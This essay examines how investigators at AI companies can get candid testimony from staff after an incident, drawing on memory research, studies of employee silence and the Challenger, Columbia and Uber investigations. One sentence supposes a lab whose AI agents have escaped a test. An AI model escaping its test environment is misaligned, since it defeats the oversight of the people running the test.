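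Software teams have borrowed these methods to investigate service outages. At SREcon19, a 2019 conference for engineers who keep large online services running, Thai Wood presented *Use The Interview Skills of Accident Investigators to Learn More About Incidents*. Wood advised interviewers to let people tell their story, ask for everything, encourage "I don't know" and never interrupt. The slides cite the test with Florida detectives and a course on cognitive interviewing for accident investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board. They show that the method has reached the profession closest to AI engineering, but they contain no evidence that it helps engineers recall outages better.

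Wood also advised against following a template, because a checklist can make people feel that the interviewer sees them only as a source of information. This seems to conflict with the evidence for written forms, but a company can use both approaches by collecting initial accounts from everyone with a form and then interviewing, without a template, the people whose accounts matter most.

### Time and practice

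A Cognitive Interview takes longer than an ordinary one. In Fisher and Geiselman's comparison of their two versions, questioning took 38.5 minutes with the revised version and 29.3 with the original. When they adjusted for the extra time, the revised version's advantage fell from about 18 correct details to 11. Part of the benefit therefore comes from spending longer with the witness, which any investigator could do without special training. The witnesses in these interviews were describing a four-minute film, so an engineer describing several weeks of decisions could need hours.

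Interviewers also find the method hard to learn. They have to listen closely, remember their questions until the witness finishes, and change their plan as the witness talks. The Florida detectives fully used many of the new techniques only after someone had gone through a recording with each of them. The one trained detective who did not improve was the only one who had not followed the procedures. An evaluation published by the Home Office in 2001 found that police in England and Wales rarely used the Cognitive Interview with witnesses, although officers had learned it in their PEACE training. An AI company that sends its staff on a one-day course should therefore expect many of them to go back to asking rapid questions unless someone reviews their recordings.

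If time is short, interviewers can prioritize the mental return to the setting and the instruction to report everything, which Horry and colleagues describe as the most effective parts of the method. Interviewers also use these two steps the most, and neither takes more than a few minutes to explain.

### Asking experts how they decided

Nearly all this research measures how many details people remember about something they saw, not how well they explain a decision. The critical decision method fits the manager's case better. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s to study how experienced fire commanders made decisions under pressure. The expert first describes one difficult incident from start to finish. The interviewer repeats the account, and together they build a timeline and mark the points where the expert could have acted differently. For each point,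 the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, expected to happen and was trying to achieve, which options they considered, and whether the situation reminded them of an earlier one. The interviewer ends with hypothetical questions, such as what a less experienced person might have done.

Human Factors 101's *Investigative interviewing*, a guide by a former safety inspector, recommends a similar method for industrial accidents. After the free account, the interviewer and witness identify the "critical junctures" together, and the interviewer asks how the situation looked to the witness at each one. For the manager, the junctures might be the first alert, the second review and the approval. At each, the interviewer could ask which screens she had open, what she thought the alerts meant, and what result would have made her stop the run.

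These questions are better than "Why did you approve it?" because they are about what she was paying attention to, which people can report more reliably than the causes of their behaviour. The answers also include claims an investigator can check. If she says she expected the alerts to stop after a software update, there may be a record of the update and of whether she looked again.

However, the method was designed to learn from experts, not to establish what happened in a disputed case. A commander's account can be useful for training firefighters even if he makes his reasoning sound more orderly than it was, but that could mislead an investigation. Asking the manager which options she considered may also prompt her to list those a careful person would have considered. The repeat of the choice blindness experiment is somewhat encouraging because careful interviewing helped people notice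 most of the swaps. But they had made their choices only moments earlier, while the manager is explaining a decision from months ago that she may have to defend.

Interviewers should ask hypothetical questions last and record the answers separately from the interviewee's account of events. An engineer who has explained that she would have paused the run after a third alert may later remember having planned to do so.

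## Why do employees hold back, and what helps them speak?

Memory techniques don't help when a witness remembers what happened but has decided not to say it. Suppose the manager clearly recalls Daniel admitting that nobody had checked the alerts, but tells the investigator only that they "discussed monitoring". She has weighed, perhaps without noticing, how an honest answer might hurt her or others and whether it would change anything. An investigator can influence that choice only by changing the likely consequences or what she believes about them.

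### What employees don't tell their bosses

Most research on whether employees speak up comes from ordinary offices. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with a boss even though they thought it was important. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up.

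They most often avoided discussing the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Some had kept quiet about how the organisation worked or performed (35%) or about ethics or fairness (20%). An investigator at an AI company would need to ask about all of these.

About 30% of employees worried about getting a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% worried about damaging a relationship they depended on, and 25% thought that speaking up would achieve nothing. Fewer feared being punished by losing a job or promotion (22.5%) or harming somebody else (20%). A promise not to dismiss anyone would therefore not address several common reasons for silence.

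Of the 34 who had held back, 26 said that colleagues knew about the problem and were uncomfortable raising it too. So if five engineers all fail to mention a weakness in the monitoring, that is poor evidence that none of them knew about it.

The sample was small and came from part-time MBA classes, so the percentages are rough. The interviewers also asked directly for examples of silence, which probably brought more to mind.

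People may follow rules about speaking up that they have never put into words. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) identified such beliefs through interviews at a large corporation, used a survey to check whether they were common elsewhere, and developed measures of five of them in two further studies. The measures helped predict silence beyond what other known factors explained. The right-hand column below applies the five beliefs to an AI incident and is conjecture.

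| Unspoken rule | What an engineer might leave out |
|---|---|
| Criticising a process means criticising the person behind it | That launch reviews had become a formality, because her boss designed them |
| Speak only with solid data or a solution | A doubt she couldn't support with numbers |
| Don't go over your boss's head | A concern she never took to her boss |
| Don't embarrass your boss in front of others | Anything that would surprise him, if he is in the room |
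| Speaking up harms your career | Anything that might make her look disloyal |

Someone who follows these rules may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that speaking can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". If an investigator asks such a witness whether she feels under pressure, she may honestly say no.

Telling a boss about a problem unprompted is different from answering an investigator's question. A direct question makes it appropriate to speak, and an investigation gives employees some hope that speaking will matter. But an investigation does much less to reduce their fear of getting a bad reputation or hurting a colleague. Nobody in these studies faced an investigator, so the studies are better evidence of why people stay silent than of how many engineers would stay silent in an interview.

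### Fear, loyalty, guilt and deference

An engineer who fears for her career will avoid facts that make her look careless, but she may talk freely about other people. An engineer who is loyal to a colleague may readily admit her own mistakes but become vague when asked about him. One of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees worried that her boss would feel she was "snitching on him", and said that she really did like him. Protecting the witness's job does not remove that worry, because the person she is loyal to would still suffer.

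Staff may also want to protect a project. An engineer who has spent two years on a model might play down a warning because she expects an alarmed board to cancel the model. Staff may also feel pressure to protect the company's image. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings from its economic research, and that at least two employees had quit over it. That dispute concerned publication, not testimony, but it suggests that some staff felt this pressure.

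Psychologists often distinguish guilt about an action, which tends to make people want to confess and repair the damage, from shame about oneself, which tends to make them hide. An interviewer who treats an engineer's mistake as proof that she is incompetent may turn her guilt into shame and make her less willing to talk.

How much a witness defers depends on who is in the room. She will hesitate to contradict her boss if he or she is there, and a company lawyer's presence may make her wonder which answer the company wants. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported a similar problem at OpenAI, where internal channels for raising concerns ran through the legal team that would also have to defend the company.

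Morrison, See and Pan studied the effect of rank more generally in a laboratory experiment and two surveys. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, they found that feeling powerless was an important cause of silence. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* adds that the effect was much weaker among employees who thought their supervisor was open to input. A supervisor who seems open to input can therefore reduce the problem, but an investigator can't assume that a witness has one.

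### Pressures particular to AI labs

There is little direct evidence on lab staff. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations, much as Milliken and colleagues would have predicted. But "AI workers" is a broad category, and meetings are more public than interviews. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns, has opened a survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta on barriers to speaking up. The survey could fill part of the gap, although people willing to answer it may be more outspoken than their colleagues.

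Most of the evidence so far is individual statements and cases. They are evidence that four pressures exist, but they don't measure how strongly any of them affects testimony.

Lab employees may hold back to protect their equity, since they often own shares in their company or will receive them if they stay. Anthropic's market value closed at about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, then fell closer to $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). An engineer there could reasonably fear that a damaging admission would lower the value of her shares, or that dismissal would cost her the ones she had yet to receive. Until a public outcry in 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic (Mills, 2026,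 *Scoop*). His choice shows that equity does not silence everyone, but there is no count of those who kept theirs and said nothing.

Labs guard their methods closely, and staff get used to not discussing their work. In November 2026, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* described DeepMind researchers whose non-disclosure agreements restricted what they could say. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports growing frustration over the same limits at the company's London laboratory. These complaints are about speaking to the public. An employee unsure what her agreement covers will plausibly also say less to an outside investigator, but this is conjecture.

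Internal reporting channels don't necessarily resolve the uncertainty. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures, presumably because asking might suggest she had something to report.

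**The job market is small.** Few companies train the most advanced models, so a witness may expect to work again with the people she is describing. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, January 2026) reported that several key employees of Thinking Machines Lab were returning to OpenAI. Such moves make a bad reputation harder to escape. They also show that companies compete hard for skilled researchers, which should help a dismissed researcher find work.

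AIWI followed six named whistleblowers. Three had founded organisations working on AI accountability, one still worked for the company where they had raised concerns, and one had won a legal case but could not find work. Six people who went public are too few to estimate the risk of answering an investigator's questions, but an engineer deciding whether to speak may think mostly of the one who could not find work.

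**Belief in the mission.** Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that its founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. An employee who believes her company is the most careful one might hide an embarrassing fact to avoid helping a less careful competitor, though this too is conjecture. The same belief can also make people speak. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers openly pressing their own companies to change.

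These examples are evidence against the claim that lab staff are generally silent. But a researcher who criticises the race to build superintelligence on principle may still refuse, out of friendship, to tell an investigator that a colleague dismissed an alert.

Staff also watch what happens to colleagues. After OpenAI dismissed three safety team members in October 2026, the three wrote that the way they were dismissed was leaving others "afraid to speak", while OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Whichever account is right, a dismissal can make remaining staff more cautious even if they don't know the true reason for it.

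### Does rapport make people more candid?

Most experiments on rapport use people who have nothing to hide. Vallano and Schreiber Compo (2011), in *A Comfortable Witness Is a Good Witness*, showed 111 students a film of a crime and exposed some of them to false details about it. When the interviewer built rapport before questioning, a smaller share of what students reported was inaccurate, mainly in their answers to open questions. This suggests that rapport can improve accuracy, but not that it makes people more candid.

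Even this benefit is uncertain. Sauerland, Brackmann and Otgaar (2018) tested children, adolescents and adults and found that rapport had little effect on how much they said, how accurate they were, or how suggestible they were. A few minutes of friendly conversation may add little when the witness is already willing to talk.

Reluctant interviewees are a better comparison for the manager. Brimbal, Meissner and colleagues (2021) trained 67 experienced investigators in rapport-based methods and had them question partly cooperative interviewees before and after the course. The investigators used the methods more after training. Using them more was associated with greater rapport, which was associated with more cooperation and, through it, more disclosure. The effect on disclosure was indirect, and investigators might also have improved through practice.

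Studies of real suspects also link humane interviewing to cooperation. Alison and colleagues (2013) analysed 418 recorded police interviews with terrorism suspects. Interviewers who showed empathy and respected the suspect's right to decide whether to talk got more cooperation and, as a result, more useful information. Even a little hostile or demanding behaviour was associated with less of both. In Sweden, Holmberg and Christianson (2002) surveyed 83 men convicted of murder or sexual offences. Those who remembered a humane interview were more likely to have confessed, while those who remembered a domineering one were more likely to have denied the crime. Neither study assigned interviewers at random, so cooperative suspects may have brought out better behaviour in the police.

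This evidence reasonably supports treating a reluctant engineer with respect, but only weakly suggests that respect will overcome a large financial or personal risk. Rapport also doesn't stop interview notes from reaching a disciplinary panel. If the manager's words end up there, her colleagues will learn not to trust the next friendly interviewer.

### Purpose, interviewer and questions

*A Guide to High-Quality Incident Information Collection from Interviews*, from the US research group Construction Safety Research Alliance, recommends opening an interview by explaining that the aim is to find facts and prevent a repeat. It also advises against promising that there will be no consequences, because the investigation is still going on. An interviewer can honestly say, "I'm here to understand how the run got approved. I don't decide on discipline, and this is who will see my notes." An interviewer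 who doesn't know who will see the notes should find out beforehand.

According to the guide, the presence of managers or human resources staff in the interview may make witnesses fear retaliation. It also describes a trade-off in choosing the interviewer, since an outsider looks more neutral but someone familiar may inspire more trust. At an AI company, a suitable compromise might be an engineer from another part of the business who understands training runs and has no influence over the witness's pay, promotion or next project. Research by Milliken and colleagues offers some indirect support for keeping the interviewer separate from the witness's management, since their interviewees told academics, in confidence, about many concerns they had never taken to a boss.

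CSRA advises interviewers to ask "what" or "how" rather than "why", which can sound like an accusation. To let the manager describe her reasoning rather than defend it, an interviewer could ask "What did the alerts mean to you that morning?" instead of "Why didn't you stop the run?"

Open questions make it easy for people who want to conceal something to leave it out without lying. *There Is Such a Thing as a Stupid Question* (Minson, Ruedy and Schweitzer, 2012) demonstrated this in an experiment where people sold a music player that they knew had crashed. Only 8% disclosed the fault when the buyer asked what they could say about the player, compared with 61% when the buyer asked whether it was right that there were no problems, and 89% when the buyer asked what problems it had.

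A question that assumes a problem can also plant one in a witness's memory, so the investigator should ask it after free recall and base it on something he already knows. Once the manager has given her own account and the records show that somebody objected to the run, he can ask, "What concerns did people raise with you?" She must then answer or knowingly mislead him, and many people who would stay silent will not lie. But the sellers had little at stake, so the question may help less with an engineer who could lose her career.

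### Accountability and just culture

Investigators in a no-blame inquiry tell staff that they will not judge them, hoping that staff will speak more freely. Critics object that this lets people escape responsibility. If a manager ignored a warning and people outside the lab were harmed, the victims may care as much about what happens to her as about better monitoring. Executives also have an obvious interest in a finding that the system, rather than any individual, was at fault.

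No-blame interviewing can also damage the investigation. CSRA found that interviewers who follow it strictly may avoid asking about a worker's own actions and turn to safer subjects such as procedures, resources and supervision. They then learn a lot about the launch process but little about how the manager used it.

Safety specialists answer these objections with "just culture", an approach that the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise in the 1990s. It protects honest mistakes but not recklessness. European aviation law adopted the same division in 2014: front-line staff should not face punishment for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but the law does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. A later version by the engineer David Marx adds a middle category and gives each kind of conduct its own response:

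| Conduct | Example at an AI lab | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The manager misreads a confusing dashboard | Support her and fix the dashboard |
| Risky habit | She skips a check that her whole team has long skipped | Coach the team and remove the reason for skipping it |
| Recklessness | She knows the alerts are serious, hides them and approves the run | Discipline |

Reason also recommended a substitution test, which asks whether a colleague with similar training might have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the manager would probably not prevent a repeat. The test is incomplete when bad practice is widespread, as accident boards found it was at NASA, because any colleague might have done the same. Investigators then also need to question the people who allowed the practice to develop.

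The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has criticised just culture for suggesting that the line between error and recklessness already exists, when somebody has to draw it. A witness who doesn't know who will draw it may keep quiet even if her conduct was innocent. Hindsight bias can also distort her account, because recklessness depends on how much risk she recognised at the time. A manager who sincerely remembers being more worried than she was could make her conduct seem more reckless, moving it from the first row of the table towards the last.

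Just culture therefore works better as a rule for what happens after an investigation than as reassurance during an interview. A company can publish the categories before any incident, have people outside the witness's management chain apply them, and require evidence from the time of the decision before calling anyone reckless. It should hold executives to the same rules as engineers, because staff who see only junior people disciplined will have good reason to doubt that the process is fair.

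## What have accident boards learned from questioning engineers?

Accident boards have to decide whether staff should speak in public or in confidence, and the investigators of the two lost space shuttles chose differently. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a presidential commission questioned engineers and managers under oath and published what they said. After the Columbia disaster in 2003, an accident board promised staff that the public would never see their statements. Both investigations found that NASA staff had tolerated a known defect for years. The comparison is useful but rough, because the cases are seventeen years apart and differ in many other ways.

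### How the Challenger commission heard about the objections

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued on a conference call with NASA that it was too cold to launch. About 30 people took part in the call, but the commission did not learn what the engineers had recommended until nearly two weeks after the accident.

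The transcript of a closed session on 10 February, published with the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), shows how easily the commission could have missed NASA's discussion with Thiokol shortly before launch. Sally Ride, an astronaut and commission member, asked whether NASA had any internal correspondence about O-rings at low temperatures. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, mentioned some test results. The centre's director then reminded him of the discussion, which Mulloy said was "not correspondence" but described anyway. He said Thiokol had pointed out that the launch would be colder than any before it, and after they discussed this, "we all concluded that there was no problem".

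Allan McDonald, who ran the rocket motor project at Thiokol, was in the room and asked to speak. He said Thiokol had at first recommended against launching if the O-rings were below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The forecast implied O-ring temperatures of 26 to 29°F. The commission's chairman, the former attorney general William Rogers, asked McDonald to stand up and repeat this more loudly.

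Mulloy's version was misleading mainly because it left out Thiokol's initial objection to the launch. Thiokol's managers withdrew it after about half an hour of private discussion and then approved the launch in writing. An investigator who asks only for the final decision will get a similar answer from an AI company whose staff argued and then agreed. It would be better to ask who wanted to wait at any point, even if they later changed their minds. Ride's question about correspondence was also too narrow. Thiokol had faxed its charts to NASA that evening, but the commission did not yet know to ask for them.

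McDonald could not explain why Thiokol had changed its recommendation, because he had been in Florida while his colleagues discussed it in Utah. Rogers told the commission to treat McDonald's account of that discussion as hearsay and to question the people who had been there.

It did so four days later, in a way that memory researchers would criticise. According to the Rogers Commission transcript, the executive director began by reading out parts of McDonald's earlier testimony, and Mulloy then began his own account. Rogers had told the witnesses that the session was informal and they need not take an oath, but he changed his mind partway through because leaving them unsworn might "look a little odd". Nine Thiokol employees took the oath together, including the engineers who had objected and the managers who had overruled them. None of them could now give an account uninfluenced by what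 others had said, and the engineers had to contradict their managers while those managers were present.

Nobody had recorded the telephone conference, so the commission asked for everyone's notes. One commissioner wanted to compare the notes to "see if they all attended the same meeting". Rogers also told witnesses to name the people they had called instead of saying they had called "the facility". Engineers at an AI company may likewise say "safety" or "infra" approved something, and an investigator then has to ask which person approved it.

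### What the engineers' testimony achieved and cost

Roger Boisjoly was the Thiokol engineer who had opposed the launch most vigorously. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he writes that before the February session, company lawyers advised witnesses to answer only yes or no and to volunteer nothing. He, McDonald and another engineer, Arnie Thompson, ignored the advice. About five days later, Boisjoly gave a commission member a packet of his memos and activity reports, which upset the company's lawyer. At a public hearing on 25 February, he contradicted his general manager, who had suggested that the engineers were divided.

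This testimony helped the Rogers Commission establish that the people who gave final approval had not known of Thiokol's first recommendation or of its engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Publicity only partly explains the testimony, since McDonald first spoke up in a closed session and Boisjoly handed over his memos in a closed interview. The public hearings made it harder for NASA or Thiokol to play down what the engineers had already said in private.

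Boisjoly says that Thiokol then cut him off from NASA and from the main work of redesigning the joint, while telling him he was important to the redesign. On 1 May, the evening before another closed session, a senior executive criticised him for airing the company's "dirty laundry". The executive told the engineers to keep telling the truth but to think about the best way to put it. The next day, Rogers asked McDonald and Boisjoly what their current jobs were. The answer angered the commission, which published the testimony.

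Thiokol denied punishing them. The Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished* reports that an interview with the company's chairman upset two senators. In it, he said things would be different "once this commission issues its report and this thing is closed" and that Thiokol did not pay people to "wander around the country gossiping". A witness could reasonably conclude that she was safe only until the investigation ended.

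After pressure from the Senate, Thiokol gave both men their positions back, though Boisjoly considered this superficial. He went on sick leave in July 1986 and never returned. McDonald stayed and is widely credited with leading the redesign. Boisjoly later sued Thiokol, and his account is one side of a bitter dispute, but the chairman's remarks support part of it. Axios' *Unheard whistles* (2026) describes five engineers who led the call for a delay and suffered greatly for it. Shortly before his death in 2016, one of them, Bob Ebeling, still blamed himself for failing to convince Thiokol and NASA.

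### Staff who saw nothing to confess

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how, thirteen months into her research, she checked three of the most controversial decisions in the case against NASA's procedures and found that staff had followed the rules. She had at first believed, as the commission's report suggested, that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule, and she had chosen the case as an example of misconduct.

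Some of the confusion came from language. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA imposed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager waived it before each later flight that year. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and allowed an exception, so a manager who said he had waived the constraint was describing what he considered proper procedure. The commissioners were angry because they took "waive" to mean "ignore" and thought he was admitting wrongdoing.

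The word "catastrophe" caused the opposite problem. Boisjoly had used it in a 1985 memo, which the commission read as a dramatic warning. But NASA had an official category for parts whose failure would be catastrophic, and more than 700 shuttle parts were in it along with the boosters, so colleagues read the word as routine. To express real alarm to each other, staff talked about having "a bad day".

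Vaughan found that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept O-ring damage through a repeated sequence. Engineers noticed damage after a flight, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and decided the risk was acceptable. The next flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and the decision became a precedent for accepting more damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The engineers who opposed the final launch had written many of the earlier analyses.

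Neither confidentiality nor rapport can solve this problem. If staff regard a practice as normal, they have nothing to hide and no reason to mention it. An investigator who asks the manager at the AI company whether she ignored a warning may get an honest "no", because her team had closed twenty similar alerts and saw that as the procedure. The investigator would learn more by asking what the team usually did with such an alert, when it had last done anything else, and what it meant by words like "noise" and "acceptable".

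The commission's choice of witnesses further hid normal practice. Government investigators had interviewed 160 people for the commission, but nearly 60% of them never testified. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the telephone conference, and the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. Vaughan attributes this to hindsight and the commission's short schedule. Its members knew that the objectors had been right, so they did not ask the other eight why the launch had seemed reasonable. This made the warning look clearer than it had been. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager who took part in the conference, told NPR forty years later that NASA had in effect asked the engineers to prove the O-rings would fail. He considered this impossible and said the engineers had actually claimed that the risk had increased significantly (The Public's Radio, *40 years after Challenger*).

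Vaughan's explanation has critics, including Boisjoly, who told her, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint is reasonable, because people decided to launch the shuttle, and some objected that night. The managers Vaughan interviewed in 1992 had also spent six years with the accident behind them, long enough to settle on an explanation, and had an obvious interest in one that cleared them of misconduct. But she relied mainly on what they had written before the accident. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interview transcripts, so she could compare what people said with what they had done at the time. She could correct the commission because it had preserved its evidence and let outsiders read it.

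### The promise to Columbia's witnesses

Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried to get military images of the damage, but managers did not pursue the request.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, chaired by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, held more than 200 formal interviews. Its *Report Volume I* (2003) explains why it promised confidentiality. People who have made mistakes, know of someone else's negligence or suspect a flaw in their organisation often fear dismissal or prosecution. The board wanted them to volunteer information and to speculate about NASA's faults more freely than they would in public. The armed forces and NASA had long promised witnesses confidentiality in safety investigations.

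Witnesses did not take an oath. Investigators recorded and transcribed each interview, and the witness signed the transcript to confirm it was accurate. Only the board's 13 members and a small number of authorised staff could read it. NASA's inspector general could attend any of the board's proceedings except those involving these statements. But the board would tell NASA and Congress if it found evidence of a crime or wilful negligence, including in confidential statements. A frightened witness might have found it hard to judge whether her conduct fell under this exception to confidentiality.

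Gehman argued that this would give the board a deeper understanding of NASA than the Challenger commission could have reached. He told reporters that "we're going to find things out that they wouldn't say in public". According to Spaceflight Now's *No 'privileged' testimony or transcripts to be made public* (2003), he also said that the board would publish a claim, such as that a meeting had been a sham, only after corroborating it, since people who are angry with their boss can say anything in confidence. Apollo Research accepted a similar restriction at OpenAI, where it needs either independent proof or the company's attestation. The Columbia board could decide whether it had enough proof without NASA's approval.

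### The objections from the public and Congress

The promise meant that the public would not hear the board question the managers who had decided how to respond to the foam strike. The best known was Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers responsible for the mission. Shortly before the board published its report, she said at a NASA press conference that the managers had used the best information they had. But reporters could not compare her answers with a confidential interview.

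Senators objected too. At a hearing on 14 May 2003, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Space Shuttle Columbia Investigation* (2006), Ernest Hollings complained that the board had promised confidentiality to make sure Congress would not receive all the material. John McCain, the chairman, was angry that no one seemed to be responsible for refusing the images. Gehman replied that the board was running two investigations at once, a public one into the physical accident and another into NASA's management and culture under the rules of a safety investigation. The board's position was that others could hold individuals accountable through a separate inquiry. That principle is sound, but it depends on someone holding that inquiry without access to the most candid evidence.

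In June, the board and the two congressional committees reached an agreement. The letters in the House Science Committee's *Agreement Reached With Gehman Board* (2003) give the terms:

| Who | Access to the confidential statements |
|---|---|
| Chair and senior opposition member of each committee | Full and unredacted, on written request |
| Other committee members | If one of those two grants it |
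| Committee staff | Up to four people chosen by each of the two leaders |
| The public | Nothing that would reveal who the witness was |

A representative of the board would bring a printed copy to a committee member, stay while the member read it, and then take it back. Members could make handwritten notes but could not share them with anyone outside the agreement.

The board kept its promise that the public would not see the statements. But witnesses who had spoken in February or March learned in June that up to 20 people in Congress, and any other members those leaders admitted, could now read their words. The House committee also said that it had a right to everything the board held and was waiving none of its powers, including the power to issue subpoenas. The board could not have enforced its promise alone if Congress had insisted on more. An investigator at an AI company should therefore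 tell witnesses both who will ordinarily read the transcript and who might be able to force its disclosure.

Gehman warned in his letter that any public release would "certainly" deter witnesses in future investigations and deprive those investigations of critical information. He cited his long military experience as support but gave no measurements.

### How records checked the Columbia interviews

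The board could check its witnesses' accounts against records, so it depended less on their honesty. On the day of the accident, NASA locked the door of Mission Control while flight controllers backed up the mission data and gave statements. They gave these initial accounts within hours, whereas McDonald's disclosure in 1986 came almost two weeks after the accident.

NASA had also recorded the meetings of Ham's team, and the board had the recordings transcribed. In one meeting, according to Aerospace America's *Steven Wallace, Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, she described the foam strike as "no safety of flight kind of issue" and more a matter of repairs before the next flight. Wallace, who sat on the board, also recalled her asking colleagues to confirm that there was no safety issue. The wording of her question mattered because it invited agreement, and the recordings preserved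 that wording, which a witness would be unlikely to remember exactly.

E-mails showed who had raised concerns and with whom. NASA's administrator told the Senate that junior engineers had written directly to very senior people, but that there were so many messages that nobody put them in order. A message in a manager's inbox is therefore weak evidence that the manager understood it.

One e-mail shows why investigators need both records and interviews. The engineer Rodney Rocha wrote a strongly worded message saying that the decision not to seek images was wrong, but never sent it. When asked why, he said he did not want to jump the chain of command. The message, which the board printed in its report, was evidence of what he thought at the time, free of hindsight, but only Rocha could explain why he didn't send it.

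To keep control of its evidence, the board also moved its documents from a NASA-owned database to a server run by the Justice Department. Gehman asked NASA to remove senior shuttle managers from roles supporting the investigation because they had been involved in the flight. METR's investigators, who drafted their report on OpenAI's premises, had much less independence.

An outsider, whom Wallace had brought in from the Federal Aviation Administration, did most of the questioning of Ham. Wallace recalls that board members would intervene if an interviewer went too far. He thought interviewers could ask difficult questions without damaging relations because they made their respect for NASA clear. This is one participant's memory after twenty years, but it fits the research on rapport with reluctant witnesses.

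The board had also learned from Vaughan, who testified as an expert. Gehman said it would be unfair to keep attacking NASA over the O-rings and the foam, which everyone now knew had been dangerous. He wanted to find other odd results that NASA had decided to accept. An AI company's investigators could likewise examine alerts that staff dismissed and that led to no harm, to see whether the decision that led to the accident was unusual at the time.

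### The company as a party to the investigation

Under its party system, the NTSB, the US transport accident board, invites organisations whose staff or products were involved in an accident to supply technical experts. These experts join the groups that collect facts and may take part in interviews. They do not help the board decide the probable cause, although their organisation can submit its own view. The organisation cannot send a lawyer or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages, and it needs the board's approval to release information about the investigation.

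The main argument for this is that outsiders often cannot interpret the evidence alone. In a talk published by the Flight Test Safety Committee, an NTSB investigator said that his agency could not interpret a test aircraft's data without the company's help. He told companies to secure every copy of the data and not to use it for a separate accident investigation. If a company reached its own conclusion, the two sides might argue for months over who was right, and the public would suspect the company of hiding something. He also advised company staff never to enter the cockpit of a crashed aircraft alone, even though they would do no harm there.

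AI developers would probably find the ban on separate investigations the hardest rule to accept. An airline can usually keep flying while the board investigates, but a lab whose agents have escaped a test may need to find the cause that day. When test pilots made a similar complaint, the NTSB answered that the company could continue its technical work as long as the board was involved.

Critics of the party system worry that a company could use its early knowledge of the evidence to prepare for lawsuits. A 1999 RAND study warned that the parties' interest in litigation could conflict with the investigation and recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent experts. The system is also a problem for witnesses, because an employee may have to describe a manager's mistake in front of someone from her own company.

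NTSB rules give witnesses some protection by letting each choose one representative, who need not be a lawyer. The representative can support and advise the witness but cannot add to her testimony or argue for her employer's interests, and the investigator can remove a representative who does. An engineer may still accept the company's lawyer because the company pays, or because refusing might look disloyal.

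The NTSB does not normally offer the confidentiality that Columbia's witnesses received. It often puts interview transcripts or summaries in a public file. Wallace, who came from civil aviation, said the military promises confidentiality but "the civilians don't do that". The law instead limits how courts can use the NTSB's work.

### Uber's automated car

The NTSB's closest case to an AI lab incident began in March 2018, when a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was a party to the investigation, and investigators questioned the person in the driver's seat and company staff.

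The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, told the NTSB that she had been watching the self-driving system's display and that neither of her phones was in use until after the crash. Streaming records showed that a television programme had been playing on her own phone, and video from inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the programme. The NTSB concluded that the phone had distracted her. Without the records, investigators might have accepted her account.

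The car's data were just as important. They showed that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. Investigators also found that Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, rarely checked whether they were paying attention, and had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. Although Uber was a party to the investigation, the NTSB also said that the company's inadequate safety culture had contributed.

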